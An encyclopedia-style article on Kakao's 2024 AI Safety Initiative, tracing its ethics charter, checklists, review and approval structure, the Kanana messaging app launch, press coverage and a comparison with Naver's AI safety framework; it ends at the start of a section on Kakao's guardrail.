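# The Kakao AI Safety Initiative, announced at the if(kakao) 2024 developer conference

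## Kakao and its AI ethics rules before October 2024

The Kakao AI Safety Initiative (Kakao ASI) is the South Korean internet company Kakao's internal guideline for finding, assessing and handling the risks of its AI systems. ASI here stands for AI Safety Initiative, not artificial superintelligence. Kakao presented the initiative in October 2024 at its developer conference, if(kakao). It builds on the rules about algorithms that Kakao had been writing for almost seven years.

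Kakao runs KakaoTalk, the most widely used messenger in South Korea. In the third quarter of 2026 it had 49.68 million monthly active users in a country of about 52 million people, according to 정 (2026), in *카카오, 3분기 매출 2조867억·영업익 2403억원⋯카톡 광고·커머스 성장 [종합]*. The group has built payments, taxi hailing, maps, music streaming and web comics around the messenger, according to Kakao's (2024) yearly environmental, social and governance (ESG) report. An AI feature inside KakaoTalk can therefore reach most of the population, and it operates close to users' private material. Kakao's chief executive, Chung Shina, treats that closeness as a commercial strength, telling investors in November 2026 that KakaoTalk already holds the context of its users' daily lives, interests and relationships, which rival AI assistants have to fetch from other companies' services, according to 정 (2026), in *[컨콜 종합] 카카오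 "더 속도감 있게 AI 서비스 확대*.

### From the 2018 charter to the 2023 self-check tool

In January 2018 Kakao published its Algorithm Ethics Charter, a short list of principles for developing and running algorithms. Kakao calls it the first of its kind from a Korean company, and the Korean press has repeated this. The current English text, Kakao's *AI Ethics*, has eight clauses, five of them from the original. In those five, Kakao commits to developing algorithms for human benefit and within social ethics, keeping their results free of bias, handling training data ethically, and preventing manipulation from inside or outside the company. It also commits to explaining its algorithms to users, but only as far as the explanation "does not compromise corporate competitiveness".

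Kakao added the other three clauses as its services changed. The group's technology ethics report, *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), dates the clause on inclusion to August 2019, the one on protecting children and young people to July 2020, and the one on privacy to May 2022. Lee, in *Kakao Launches 3rd Privacy Advisory Committee and Revises Algorithm Ethics Charter*, reported that a newly appointed committee of six outside experts, most of them lawyers or law professors, added the privacy clause as their first piece of work. Kakao announced at the same time that it planned inspections and privacy impact assessments across its services.

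None of the eight clauses specifies who must check an algorithm or when during development. Kakao trained all its employees in algorithm ethics in 2021, but it had no group-wide body for the subject until 25 July 2022, when Kakao (2022) announced a technology ethics committee, called the Tech for Good Committee in English. Lee Chae-young, the head of Kakao's technology division, chaired it, and most of the other seven members were chief technology officers of affiliates such as Kakao Games, Kakao Pay and Kakao Mobility. The committee was to check that services followed AI ethics rules, assess risk and make algorithms more transparent. Kakao also set up a Human Rights and Tech Ethics Team to write policy, and said each affiliate would create its own ethics unit.

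The committee's main product was the Guidelines for Responsible AI of March 2023, a set of nine clauses for the whole group. According to Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes First Technology Ethics Report*, the guidelines kept the charter's main principles and added ethical data collection and training, guarding against social bias, and fuller explanation of algorithms. The charter already had a clause on each of those subjects, so these additions mostly expanded on existing clauses. But human rights now had its own clause, and in another clause Kakao acknowledged that AI is imperfect and can have social effects its designers never intended.

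The relationship between the charter and the guidelines is a little unclear. In a press release on its presentation at a United Nations forum, Kakao (2024) said the guidelines came from revising the charter. But in 2024 Kakao Mobility and the group's IT affiliate DKTechin adopted both documents as their principles, and Kakao Healthcare adopted the charter.

Principles this general give developers little guidance for their daily work. Kakao addressed this with a self-check tool of 63 questions, which it dates to November 2023 and says was meant to keep the nine clauses from remaining mere declarations. A task force of planners, service managers and developers spent several months on a draft. Kakao then piloted it internally to check whether the questions were valid and whether staff could realistically answer them, and revised the draft based on their feedback. The questions follow the life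 of an AI system from planning to operation, and each one links back to the guidelines. Someone collecting training data, for example, could use the questions for that stage to look for risks and see which principles were at stake.

Kakao also took two smaller steps in 2023. In April it created a task force to support AI policy, and in June it gave employees a minimal policy on using generative AI at work. Asia Economy reported that the committee held 11 regular meetings that year, but that figure does not show how many services the committee examined or changed.

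### The 2024 subcommittee and the core checklist

Kakao reorganized its AI ethics governance in April 2024, while it was trying to repair its reputation. In the ESG report, Choi Se-jung, the chair of Kakao's ESG committee, wrote about the criticism the company had drawn in 2023 and the need to regain public trust. Kakao had also set up an outside body, the Compliance and Trust Committee, to review legal and ethical problems before major decisions.

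The technology ethics committee became the Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee, under the ESG committee of the council that coordinates Kakao's affiliates. The new subcommittee is meant to be a "control tower" that sets a single policy for the group, checks risks in advance and responds to them. Kakao describes the old committee as a consensus organization, in which affiliates shared the state of their ethics work and discussed direction. But when Kakao launched that committee, it listed risk assessment among its tasks. Either the committee never fully took up that task, or Kakao later played it down to emphasize the contrast with the new subcommittee.

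Membership rose from eight companies to ten. Kakao Style and Kakao Healthcare joined, and DKTechin replaced Kakao Brain, which had merged into it. The heads of technology ethics at the member companies meet once a month to set the group's direction. The managers who do the daily work also meet monthly to turn those decisions into concrete steps and pass them on to the affiliates. A Group Technology Ethics Team supports both meetings.

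Lee Sang-ho chaired the subcommittee and also led Kanana X, the Kakao unit in charge of AI services. He therefore had authority over the products and was responsible for both the group's ethics policy and getting AI services built. Kakao's account of the structure includes no separate check on this dual role. In the same month, Kakao created an AI Safety team inside Kanana X to review models and services for risk.

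The subcommittee's most concrete rule is the core checklist for safe AI, a version of the 63-question tool reworked for use by every service in the group. The subcommittee's members agreed on the checklist in June 2024. Kakao's policy timeline lists it under September, which may be when it came into use. Kakao Entertainment, the group's media company, introduced an electronic approval process for it that month.

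The checklist divides the work on an AI service into four stages:

1. planning and design
2. data collection and processing
3. development or planning of the AI model, and its implementation
4. operation and monitoring

Across these stages, the affiliate checks seven items that the subcommittee selected from the longer tool as essential. Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* lists bias and transparency among them and describes the test as whether developers fully considered all seven during their work.

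Before an affiliate launches or updates an AI service, its technology or AI leader fills in the form, and the affiliate's head of technology ethics is responsible for it. Lawyers then review the completed form, the affiliate's chief executive signs it, and the affiliate files it with the subcommittee.

The signature is probably the strongest part of the design, since a chief executive who has signed cannot easily claim ignorance later. The filing is weaker because, in Kakao's description, the subcommittee receives and stores the form, while the company that wants to launch the product gives the approval. A full control tower could hold back a launch, but Kakao does not say the subcommittee can do so.

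Kakao concedes that a completed checklist cannot guarantee that a service is free of every risk, but it sees value in having turned its best efforts into a systematic procedure. In the foreword to the ethics report, Lee Sang-ho called it impossible to foresee and answer every problem that has not yet happened. Lee said the subcommittee aimed to review likely side effects beforehand and to limit the damage from those that occur anyway by dealing with them quickly. That standard is reasonable, but it is hard for an outsider to apply because the forms stay inside the group.

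### Outside commitments in 2024

On 12 April 2024, Kakao announced that it had joined the AI Alliance, a community for open AI research that IBM and Meta lead and that started in December 2023. Kakao was the first Korean member among about a hundred companies, universities and research institutes, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Joins AI Alliance as First Domestic Member... "Collaborating to Build Ecosystem"*. It joined the trust and safety group, one of the alliance's six working groups.

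As a member, Kakao was expected to take part in shared projects on safety, education and policy. Kakao said it wanted to keep Korean AI standards level with those abroad and to have Korean criteria reflected in international standards as they took shape. Joining did not by itself oblige Kakao to change its own products.

The second commitment, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, dealt more with Kakao's own conduct. Kakao and 13 other companies announced it at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. The other Korean signatories were Samsung Electronics, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Naver; the foreign ones included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The Korea Times (2024) described the pledge as voluntary.

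Much of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) concerns investment, training and access to technology, but its signatories also commit to "robust internal governance and risk management policies" for AI development. The companies pledge to identify and evaluate vulnerabilities and risks, use the results of their own evaluations to develop their models, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. They also agree to consider the results of outside evaluations, such as those of a government AI safety institute, "where appropriate". In addition, they promise to share good practice in safety testing, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses, and to work towards methods such as watermarking that let users recognize AI-generated content.

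The pledge has no deadline, penalty or provision for verifying compliance, so Kakao's signature is weak evidence of what the company did afterward. The pledge is still useful as a standard for comparison because it outlines the kind of system Kakao publicly agreed to have.

### What Kakao still lacked

Compared with that outline, Kakao's rules in the summer of 2024 had strong principles but little on evaluation. Kakao's own assessment in its ESG report was similar, rating its progress on AI ethics as medium on a scale of low, medium and high. The same report lists technology ethics among the 12 issues that matter most to the company, with one of the two lowest scores for likelihood of impact.

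The core checklist could show whether a team had thought about bias or transparency, but it did not distinguish serious risks from minor ones. As Kakao describes the process, the same seven items and signature apply to every AI service, whether it suggests birthday presents or holds long conversations with teenagers.

Before October 2024, KakaoBank, the group's online bank, was the only part of the group that ranked AI risks and matched the level of approval to the rank. Under an AI governance policy adopted in September 2023, it rates each AI model as high, medium or low risk. High- and medium-risk models must pass a set of checks at each stage of their life cycle. The checks are optional for low-risk models. High-risk models also need approval from the bank's chief AI governance officer.

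In December 2023 Ha Jin-hwa, a manager in Kakao's Human Rights and Tech Ethics Team, described a procedure of identifying risks, ranking the resulting tasks and fixing the problems, as quoted in Asia Economy's *Kakao Shares AI Ethics Policy at International Event*. But Kakao's own timeline of its ethics policies up to September 2024 lists no document that sets out such a procedure for the whole company, with criteria for how serious a risk is and rules for who decides how to respond. Kakao's enterprise risk management (ERM) committee had reviewed risks of every kind across the company since December 2022, but Kakao did not connect the assessment of AI risks to that committee until it introduced Kakao ASI.

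## The October 2024 conference: the Kanana launch and the safety announcement

Kakao held its developer conference, if(kakao), from 22 to 24 October 2024 at the Kakao AI Campus in Yongin, south of Seoul. The company started the conference in 2018 but cancelled the 2023 edition while under emergency management, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lagging Kakao Bets on 'Conversational AI' for Breakthrough in LLM* (2024). In 2024, Kakao made AI the theme, named the event if(kakaoAI)2024 and chose the slogan "Renewing All Connections". Nearly half of the 94 sessions dealt with AI, and the rest covered data, cloud computing, backend development and mobile technology.

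### Where the safety initiative stood in the programme

Chung Shina gave the opening keynote on the first day. In a press release issued that day, Kakao (2024) covers Kakao ASI last in its account of the keynote, after the Kanana brand, the AI models, and the group's plans for self-driving taxis and personalized financial products. One short paragraph describes what Kakao calls an all-encompassing guideline, covering an AI system from design to updates. The paragraph gives no example of a risk, no criterion for judging one, and no date from which the guideline applied.

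Lee Sang-ho, head of Kanana X, gave the second keynote, on the Kanana app. The speakers on the second day were Jung Kyu-don, Kakao's chief technology officer; Kim Byung-hak, head of the Kanana Alpha unit, who described the models in detail; and Ty McKercher of the chipmaker Nvidia, who discussed its partnership with Kakao. The technology chiefs of Kakao and its affiliates shared the last day's keynote and ended with a panel discussion.

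On the second day, Jung described an internal platform that automates data preparation, model training, validation and deployment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Introducing AI Buddy and Code Buddy from This Month* (2024). Kakao ASI covers many of the same steps, so this would have been a natural place to explain how the safety rules fit into engineering work, but the article mentions no risk checks in the platform. The article mostly concerns productivity. Jung presented AI Buddy, which searches internal rules and books meeting rooms, and Code Buddy, which helps programmers review code changes. Jung also introduced a four-stage scale of AI adoption and said Kakao was moving from the second stage to the third.

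Kakao announced the safety initiative again on 23 October, this time separately. No technical session on the subject appears in its first-day release or in press accounts of the programme. One may still have taken place among the 94 sessions, but Kakao did not promote it. The advance programme did include a session on Kanana, "A Friend Who Knows My Context, AI Mate".

### What Kakao launched as Kanana

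Kakao uses the name Kanana, formed from "Kakao", "native" and "natural", for its main AI models, new AI services and internal AI units. The language models come in three sizes: Kanana Flag, Essence and Nano. Kakao planned to build Essence and Nano into its major services. It was also developing multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and models that generate images and speech.

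The consumer product was a messaging app separate from KakaoTalk, with built-in AI assistants. Kakao planned an internal test version by the end of the year, and Jeong (2024) reported in *Kakao to launch AI messenger service Kanana in H1 2025* that the public launch was planned for the first half of 2025.

The app has two assistants, which Kakao calls AI mates. Nana belongs to one user. It answers by text or voice, summarizes documents and remembers what it reads in the user's group chats as well as in private conversation. If friends discuss a conference in a group chat, Nana can later remind its user of the schedule and what to bring. Kana belongs to a group chat. It can set and grade a quiz on papers a study group has read, or summarize the conversation for someone who joins late. It can also message one member privately, for example to suggest a place for a date.

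Several of these features raise safety or privacy questions, and group memory raises the most serious ones. Nana's reminders use information from a shared conversation in a private one, so the assistant has to process messages from people other than its user, and the user's consent does not obviously cover them. Kakao limited Kana's memory to the group chats where it is active, but described no similar limit for Nana.

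The accounts also differ on how much the assistants keep. Kakao wrote that Kanana remembers "key information", while Jeong reported that the two assistants can remember all conversations in the app. The difference affects how much a leak could expose. In May 2024, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, had already fined Kakao a record 15.1 billion won (about $11 million) over a leak in which personal data was stolen from KakaoTalk's open chat rooms. According to Yonhap's *Kakao fined record 15.1 bln won for leak* (2024), the commission found that Kakao had not encrypted users' temporary IDs and faulted it for failing to inspect the problem after others had raised concerns.

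Kana's private messages, which the press called a whisper function, create a smaller problem. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kakao's new AI messaging app will speak in the voices of K-pop* explained that a member can consult the AI without the others knowing. That is harmless when someone is looking for a restaurant, but less so in an argument, where the others may want to know whether a friend or a machine wrote the words they are reading. The same newspaper reported that users could give the AI the voice of a K-pop artist signed to Kakao Entertainment, while Kakao described only a demonstration of a voice model trained on its artists' voices. Either way, synthetic voices of real singers raise questions about consent and impersonation.

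The other concern is emotional dependence. According to *Kakao’s AI service Kanana aims for ‘next KakaoTalk’* (Jie, 2024), Chung wanted Kanana to be more than a conversational service and become a user's closest friend. Kakao added that the assistant improves in proportion to the time it spends with a user. Such a product does better commercially as people grow more attached to it.

Kakao knew of this risk. In the same month, it worked with the Korean Society of AI Ethics on a tenth clause for its Guidelines for Responsible AI. In the clause, Kakao promises to try to prevent people from relying on AI in ways that weaken their autonomy or endanger them. To explain the clause, Kakao cited cases in which over-reliance on imperfect technology had threatened human life. Its first-day release on Kanana does not mention the clause.

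### What the executives said

Chung's quoted remarks from the conference are about the product. In the keynote, Chung called connecting relationships Kakao's main strength and said its AI services should be "highly personalized, taking into account the user's context and emotions". At the end of the release, Chung talks about making advanced technology easy for Kakao's 50 million users to use.

Kakao's release does not quote Chung, the chief executive, on the safety initiative. It says only that Chung "emphasized" the new framework. The release then says that Kakao ASI symbolizes the company's commitment to protecting users' everyday life. That statement is Kakao's own, though a reader could easily attribute it to Chung.

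Lee Sang-ho made the boldest claims for Kanana, saying it would become the mainstream service of the generative AI era, as KakaoTalk had been in the mobile era. The Korea JoongAng Daily also quoted him as expecting it to be "the world's first AI to offer its services based on group contexts". Lee chaired the group's technology ethics subcommittee, but none of the quoted remarks from the conference address the risks of group memory.

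Kim Kyung-hoon, the leader of the AI Safety team, does not appear in the reports of the conference. Kim's account came two months later, in the group's technology ethics report of 24 December. Kim wrote that Kakao had introduced safety evaluations, built Kakao ASI and developed a guardrail, software that filters an AI model's inputs and outputs, because it expected AI's influence on society to grow as more people used it. Kim described these steps as a foundation and said Kakao would build them into its services and models in 2025.

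By that account, most of the practical application was still to come when Kakao made its announcement. But elsewhere in the same report, Kakao says it developed and applied the framework during 2024, though it doesn't say there which model or service was involved. The two statements are compatible if the first uses were small or internal. Kim, the person responsible for the work, gives the more cautious account.

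### How the press covered the two announcements

Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification* (2024) is devoted to the 23 October announcement. It stays close to Kakao's wording, repeating the description of a comprehensive guideline and the list of stages, in the same order, from Kakao's release of the day before. It then describes the initiative's three elements, which are ethical principles, a risk management cycle and a governance structure. It adds that Kakao ASI covers risks that people cause as well as those that AI causes, including risks from negligence or mistakes.

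The reporter quotes no executives or outside experts, and does not ask whether Kakao had tried the system on a product or what would happen to a product that failed. "Has established" is Kakao's claim about its own system, which the newspaper repeated without checking.

Jeong, writing for the business news site KED Global, and Jie, for the Korea Herald, both reported on the first day and quoted from Chung's keynote, but neither mentioned the safety initiative. Asia Business Daily's first-day story did not mention it either. There appears to be no independent criticism or endorsement of Kakao ASI from the time of the conference. Their absence is weak evidence about the initiative's quality, because Kakao had given outsiders very little to examine.

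Kanana received far more attention than Kakao ASI, and some of it was sceptical. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Unveils New AI Brand 'Kanana'... Aiming for Hyper-Personalized Services* (2024) notes that Kakao had a reputation for lagging behind its domestic rival Naver. It describes the launch as a move away from competing on AI models and towards services that use AI, and asks whether Kanana can rescue a company in crisis. The newspaper's article on Kakao ASI a day later has no comparable assessment.

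Jeong was harsher, calling the market's response to Kakao's AI efforts chilly and reporting fears that a separate messenger would take users away from KakaoTalk. Kakao had released a Korean language model, KoGPT, in 2021 without impressing the market, and had indefinitely postponed its successor. Kakao's shares fell 5.2% to 37,350 won on the day of the launch, though a single day's fall does not show what investors thought of Kanana.

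Some of the Kanana coverage was less independent. The business article *Kakao introduces its first ever AI assistant Kanana* (2024) announced that Kakao had "officially entered" the AI competition. Design Compass' *Kanana* (2024), in a design newsletter, follows Kakao's release almost phrase by phrase in its account of the K-pop voice demonstration. Even the critical reporters asked commercial questions, about Naver, the share price and KakaoTalk's users. Jeong, Jie and Asia Business Daily all described an assistant that remembers group conversations, but none asked what the other people in the group would have agreed to.

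### A condition of the launch, or reassurance for it

Kakao presented Kanana, its most personal product, in the same keynote as its safety rules, possibly because it saw the rules as requirements Kanana would have to meet before release. The timing fits this explanation, since the AI Safety team was already six months old and Kakao still had time to assess the app before the public could use it. Under the governance structure Kakao set out in December, management gives final approval to deploy a model after a risk assessment, which formally makes safety a condition of release.

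In December 2024, Kakao also asked the Personal Information Protection Commission to review Kanana's design before launch, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao AI Chatbot 'Kanana' Data Not Stored or Trained by OpenAI*. This is the best evidence that Kakao took the app's privacy problems seriously, since the same regulator had fined it that May. But the review concerned compliance with privacy law, so it is weak evidence of whether Kakao ASI could delay a product.

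The other explanation is that Kakao meant the initiative to reassure users, investors and officials, which it had good reason to do. Besides the fine, it was dealing with the detention of its founder, Kim Beom-su, who also chaired the council that coordinates the group's affiliates. About three months before the launch, Maeil Business Newspaper's *Kakao faces judicial risk ahead of Kakao AI’s release* (2024) reported that the company was reconsidering its plans, including the timing of its AI service.

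Kakao's AI Safety team is responsible for improving the company's public image on AI as well as reviewing risks. The group that reviews AI services with it includes public relations and branding staff. The team also belongs to Kanana X, the unit that was building the app. Kakao's ethics report classifies the group's 40 activities of 2024 under safety, transparency, inclusion and privacy. Only the announcement of Kakao ASI appears under all four headings, and that entry does not cover any assessment carried out under the initiative.

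The explanations are compatible, since a company can mean its safety rules sincerely and also use them to make a launch more palatable. But reassurance fits the record from October 2024 better. Kakao offered a statement of commitment but no test results, and no executive is on record at the conference as saying that Kanana had to pass an assessment under Kakao ASI before release. The first safety results under the framework mentioned in Kakao (2025) came nine months later, in July 2025, and were for a language model, Kanana-1.5, rather than the app with the group memory.

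## What the initiative contains and how a decision is made

Kakao ASI consists of ethical principles, a risk management cycle and a governance structure. The principles are older than the initiative, while the other two elements were new in October 2024. The governance structure links the risk management cycle to the executives who approve a launch.

### The ten principles

The principles are Kakao's Guidelines for Responsible AI from 2023. In autumn 2024, Kakao added a tenth principle and sorted all ten into three tiers, according to its ethics report. The first tier holds a single "universal" principle, social ethics, which requires all work on AI to stay within society's ethics and serve human benefit and happiness. The second tier contains inclusiveness and human rights, and the third contains the other seven principles. The tiers run from general values to practical detail. Kakao does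 not present them as a ranking for settling conflicts between principles, such as when fully explaining a system would help both its users and its attackers.

Several clauses concern fair treatment. Kakao wants people to be able to use its AI equally, regardless of age or disability, and promises to guard against discrimination based on gender, race, origin or religion. Under the human rights clause, Kakao also tries to prepare remedies for people whose rights its AI puts at risk. The transparency clause commits Kakao to telling users what the AI in a service is for, how the service uses it and what risks it carries, with the same exception for corporate competitiveness as in the 2018 charter.

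The clauses on security, privacy and user protection come closest to describing procedures. They call for a security system that meets legal requirements, a way to handle abnormal AI behaviour, and continued checks that user protection measures work. The last two clauses are the 2023 acknowledgement that AI is imperfect and the new clause on user autonomy.

Kakao began working on rules for direct contact between people and AI in the first half of 2024. The resulting clause on over-reliance covers mental and social safety as well as physical safety. Kakao's report dates the clause to October in one place and November in another. On 25 November, Ha Jin-hwa of the Group Technology Ethics Team presented it at a United Nations forum in Geneva. In Kakao's press release, Byeon Sun-yong, a professor of ethics education who had helped write the clause, called it "a crucial response" to overdependence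 and obsession.

The clause addresses a real risk in a product like Kanana, but it commits Kakao only to "endeavor" to prevent excessive dependence. It does not define "excessive", so a developer can't tell from it whether two hours a day with an assistant is too much, or whether the warning sign is a user who stops talking to friends.

### The risk management cycle

Staff identify a risk, assess it and respond to it. They repeat this cycle from design through development, testing, deployment, monitoring and updates. The repetition matters because an update can bring back a problem that an earlier version had solved.

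According to its developer documentation, Kakao classifies a risk as technical if the AI generates it and ethical if a person does. A chatbot that invents a bank's phone number would pose a technical risk, while a user who fakes a photograph of a classmate would pose an ethical one. An engineer who forgets to remove home addresses from training data would also pose an ethical risk, since Kakao includes negligence and mistakes in that category.

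These labels differ from everyday usage. Most people would call it an ethical problem if a model marked down job applications from women, but Kakao's definition makes it a technical problem if the fault lies in the model. Kakao also warns in its documentation that a model can learn or amplify biases in its training data. Such a risk could fit either label, because people chose the data and the model made the result worse. Kakao does not explain whether it gets one label or both.

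The classification is still useful because knowing the cause of a risk often helps in choosing a fix. Engineers can retrain a model that invents facts, while a careless data team needs better procedures and a malicious user needs to be blocked. Kakao says it assesses each risk according to its characteristics, uses the results to set priorities and then prepares a response.

Lee Sang-ho gave some idea of the risks Kakao has in mind at the 2025 conference. According to Kakao's (2025) summary of his talk, language models lose some information when they store it, which can lead to false answers. They can also pick up harmful material from the vast amount of text they train on, and a conversational interface makes misuse easy. The first two would be technical risks in Kakao's terms, while misuse is at least partly an ethical risk because it requires a person.

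Kakao at first assessed models manually, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도*. Staff sent prompts from benchmark datasets to each model, collected the answers, and judged and scored the dangers. The published descriptions of the initiative do not include the scoring scale.

### Who reviews and who approves

The AI Safety team runs the cycle, shares the results and keeps Kakao ASI up to date through research and monitoring. The ERM Committee then reviews the assessment and must agree to it. The committee also decides which matters top management must decide. Management gives final approval to deploy a model once its risk assessment is complete.

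The committee holds a regular monthly meeting, on the Thursday of the last week, to consider problems that risk staff in Kakao's units collect and report. These reports give the committee a view of the whole company. But most of its information about an AI product presumably comes from the AI Safety team, and a monthly meeting is a slow way to handle a product that changes every week.

Much of the practical work happens earlier, in the AI Guardians task force. This is one of two task forces under the AI Safety team; the other builds Kakao's guardrail. In AI Guardians, the team works with staff from legal affairs, privacy, security, external relations, and public relations and branding. The review has four steps:

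1. The team building a service asks for a review.
2. The task force returns its comments and the results of a safety evaluation.
3. The service team makes improvements.
4. The task force delivers its final opinion, apparently to top management.

Kim Kyung-hoon, the AI Safety leader, described a similar loop at the October 2026 conference. In 박's account of the talk, the AI Safety team reports upward once the risk has fallen to an acceptable level, and the service launches after the company-wide risk management organization approves it. 박 does not mention a separate decision by top management. Kakao may have changed the procedure, or the committee may settle routine cases itself.

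Kim also acknowledged that it is hard to put every service through this process, so Kakao gives its teams guidelines to use in advance, including the core checklist. A service could apparently launch with a completed checklist but no full review. Kakao has not published how it decides which services get a full review.

### An illustration: the assistant that repeats a private remark

The following example is invented, and its test figures are not Kakao's. Suppose Kakao is developing an assistant that works in both private and group chats. A user tells it privately that she is looking for another job. Two days later, a colleague asks in the group chat who will lead a project in the spring, and the assistant replies that the user may have left by then.

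If the service team asks for a review during design, the privacy staff may notice that the assistant uses one memory for both kinds of chat and identify the risk before any remark leaks. The principles on privacy and user protection apply, and so does transparency if users don't know what the assistant remembers. The risk is technical if the model ignores an instruction to keep private remarks private, and ethical if a planner combined the memories without considering the consequences or a colleague tricks the assistant into revealing those remarks.

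To assess the risk, testers plant 1,000 private remarks and then question the assistant in group chats. It repeats four of them. At that rate, 0.4%, a million such conversations would produce 4,000 leaks. The testers also have to consider severity, since leaking a lunch plan does much less harm than leaking news of a pregnancy.

The service team responds by separating the two memories, and a second test finds no leaks. The task force gives a favourable opinion, the ERM Committee agrees with the assessment, and management approves the launch. When Kakao replaces the underlying model a year later, the cycle starts again.

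The service team might instead argue that separate memories would ruin the product, and offer a filter that cuts the leaks from four in 1,000 to one. Someone would then have to decide whether that rate is acceptable, and Kakao's ethics report and developer documentation contain no figure for making that decision.

### What Kakao leaves undefined

Neither document contains a scale for how severe or likely a risk is, a score that a model must reach, or a finding that would automatically stop a release. The ethics report refers readers to an article on the initiative in Kakao's monthly series *Tech Ethics*, titled "더 안전하고 더 책임있는 AI를 위한 카카오의 실천". Management's power to approve a model implies a power to refuse it, but Kakao does not explain what would follow a refusal or what would lead it to withdraw a service already in use.

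A company may have reasons to keep some details of its rules private. Developers may treat a published threshold as a target, and the right limit for a shopping assistant may be wrong for a health service. But a company can publish the structure of its rules without every number, as KakaoBank has done by disclosing its three risk levels and the controls for each.

Kakao's descriptions of the initiative also mention no outside audit. The certification company BSI Korea provided assurance for Kakao's 2024 ESG report, which mentions Kakao ASI, but according to Kakao (2025) the assurance covers the data in the report, excluding the section on the wider group. It does not cover decisions to release AI models.

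South Korea's science ministry published a safety evaluation of Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 in December 2025, as reported in MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Kakao also carries out joint evaluations with the country's AI Safety Institute. The institute had kept its model evaluation results private since its launch in November 2024, and decided to start releasing them only in June 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*.

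In October 2026, *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (유, 2026) described Kakao and Naver as combining their own assessments with outside verification. That is a fair description for Kakao's models. But an audit of the initiative would have to establish whether anyone at Kakao read the risk assessment before a launch or overruled it, and testing a model's answers cannot show that.

### Naver's framework as a comparison

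Naver published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, four months before Kakao's announcement. It starts from much more extreme dangers than Kakao's initiative does: loss of control, meaning AI systems that severely disempower the human species, and misuse, such as the development of biochemical weapons (NAVER, 2024).

For loss of control, Naver aims to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. It suggests the amount of computing used in training as an indicator of capability. For misuse, it sorts systems by their purpose and by their need for safety guardrails:

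| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until the company adds safety measures |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorized users | Do not deploy |

Kakao's published material has no equivalent to the bottom right cell of Naver's matrix. Naver decided in advance that some results would rule out a release, and such a rule is harder to set aside when a launch date is close. Naver also gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee, while Kakao refers only to management. But Naver's framework gives no figure that separates a low need for guardrails from a high one, so much still depends on the judgement of the people filling in the matrix.

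Kakao's approach suits a company that mainly deploys consumer services. A messaging app is far more likely to leak private information, insult someone or encourage dependence than to disempower humanity. Its risks can also grow without any improvement in the model. For example, giving an assistant access to group chats requires no additional training, so an evaluation triggered by the computing power used in training would miss the change. By 2025 Kakao was also offering OpenAI's ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk. Kakao does not control how OpenAI trains the model, so the service around it is even more important.

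The case for Naver's approach is that rare harms can be severe enough to need their own rule. A consumer company that builds capable models or gives millions of people access to them cannot assume that others will deal with dangerous uses. Kakao's cycle can cover such risks, but it doesn't require staff to look for them.

Naver later moved closer to Kakao's position. In version 2.0 of its framework, published in July 2026, Naver argues that model safety alone is no longer enough and shifts its focus to services (NAVER, 2026), which supports Kakao's choice of subject. The new version sorts risks by whom they affect (users, other members of society or the AI service ecosystem) and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value or fair treatment). It has no separate category for loss of control. Naver also removed the "do not deploy" cell from its matrix, the feature that Kakao's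 design most needed. For services with the highest risk, the matrix now calls for an impact assessment before launch and continued evaluation afterwards.

### How independent the reviewers are

Because the AI Safety team was part of Kanana X in 2024, a critical finding could delay its parent unit's work. Lee Sang-ho headed both Kanana X and the group's ethics subcommittee, so a reviewer who took a disagreement to the subcommittee would have faced the head of their own unit. The team also had a duty to improve Kakao's image on AI, which involved contact with journalists, civic groups and local governments, and this gave it a reason to prefer reassuring findings. Public relations staff can still be useful in a review, because they may foresee a reaction that engineers miss.

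Two levels of approval above the team offset some of this. The ERM Committee deals with risks across the company and has less reason to protect one product's schedule. Management can refuse a release even if Kanana X wants it, though management has its own commercial interest in a launch. The committee and management both depend on the assessment they receive, so they are a better safeguard against a risk the team has reported than against one it has played down.

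Being close to the developers also has an advantage, because reviewers inside the unit are more likely to hear about a plan in time. In the illustration, separating the two memories is much easier while the assistant is still a plan than once thousands of people use it. Since the AI Guardians review starts with a request from the service team, it also helps if developers see the reviewers as colleagues.

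KakaoBank keeps that advantage while adding some independence to the review. The teams that build its AI models first check their own work, then the bank's IT internal audit team reviews the result and can ask for corrections. Naver instead placed its new AI Safety Center under its chief corporate responsibility officer in March 2026. Kakao could have kept its embedded reviewers and had a separate unit check their assessments, but its published structure has no such unit below the ERM Committee.

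Some of the overlap at Kakao has since ended. By September 2025, Lee Sang-ho was in charge of AI quality and safety, and by July 2026 Kim Se-woong chaired the renamed AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee. That month, Kakao announced a panel of seven outside experts to advise the subcommittee, according to *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics* (Lee, 2026). Kakao promised to reflect the panel's recommendations in its policies and to publish its activities, but the announcement gave the panel no power to inspect or block a release.

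The outside panel is also not fully separate from Kakao's existing work. One member, Byeon Sun-yong, helped write the user autonomy clause. Another, Kim Myung-ju, now advises Kakao on policy while directing the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates Kakao's AI jointly with the company.

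## How Kakao applied the initiative, from the first guardrail to version 2.0

In October 2024, the month it announced the initiative, Kakao began developing Safeguard by Kanana, a guardrail to filter what users send to an AI model and what the model returns. Over the next two years, Kakao released guardrail models to the public, built a platform for testing its own language models, and revised the initiative to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

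### The guardrail and its open models

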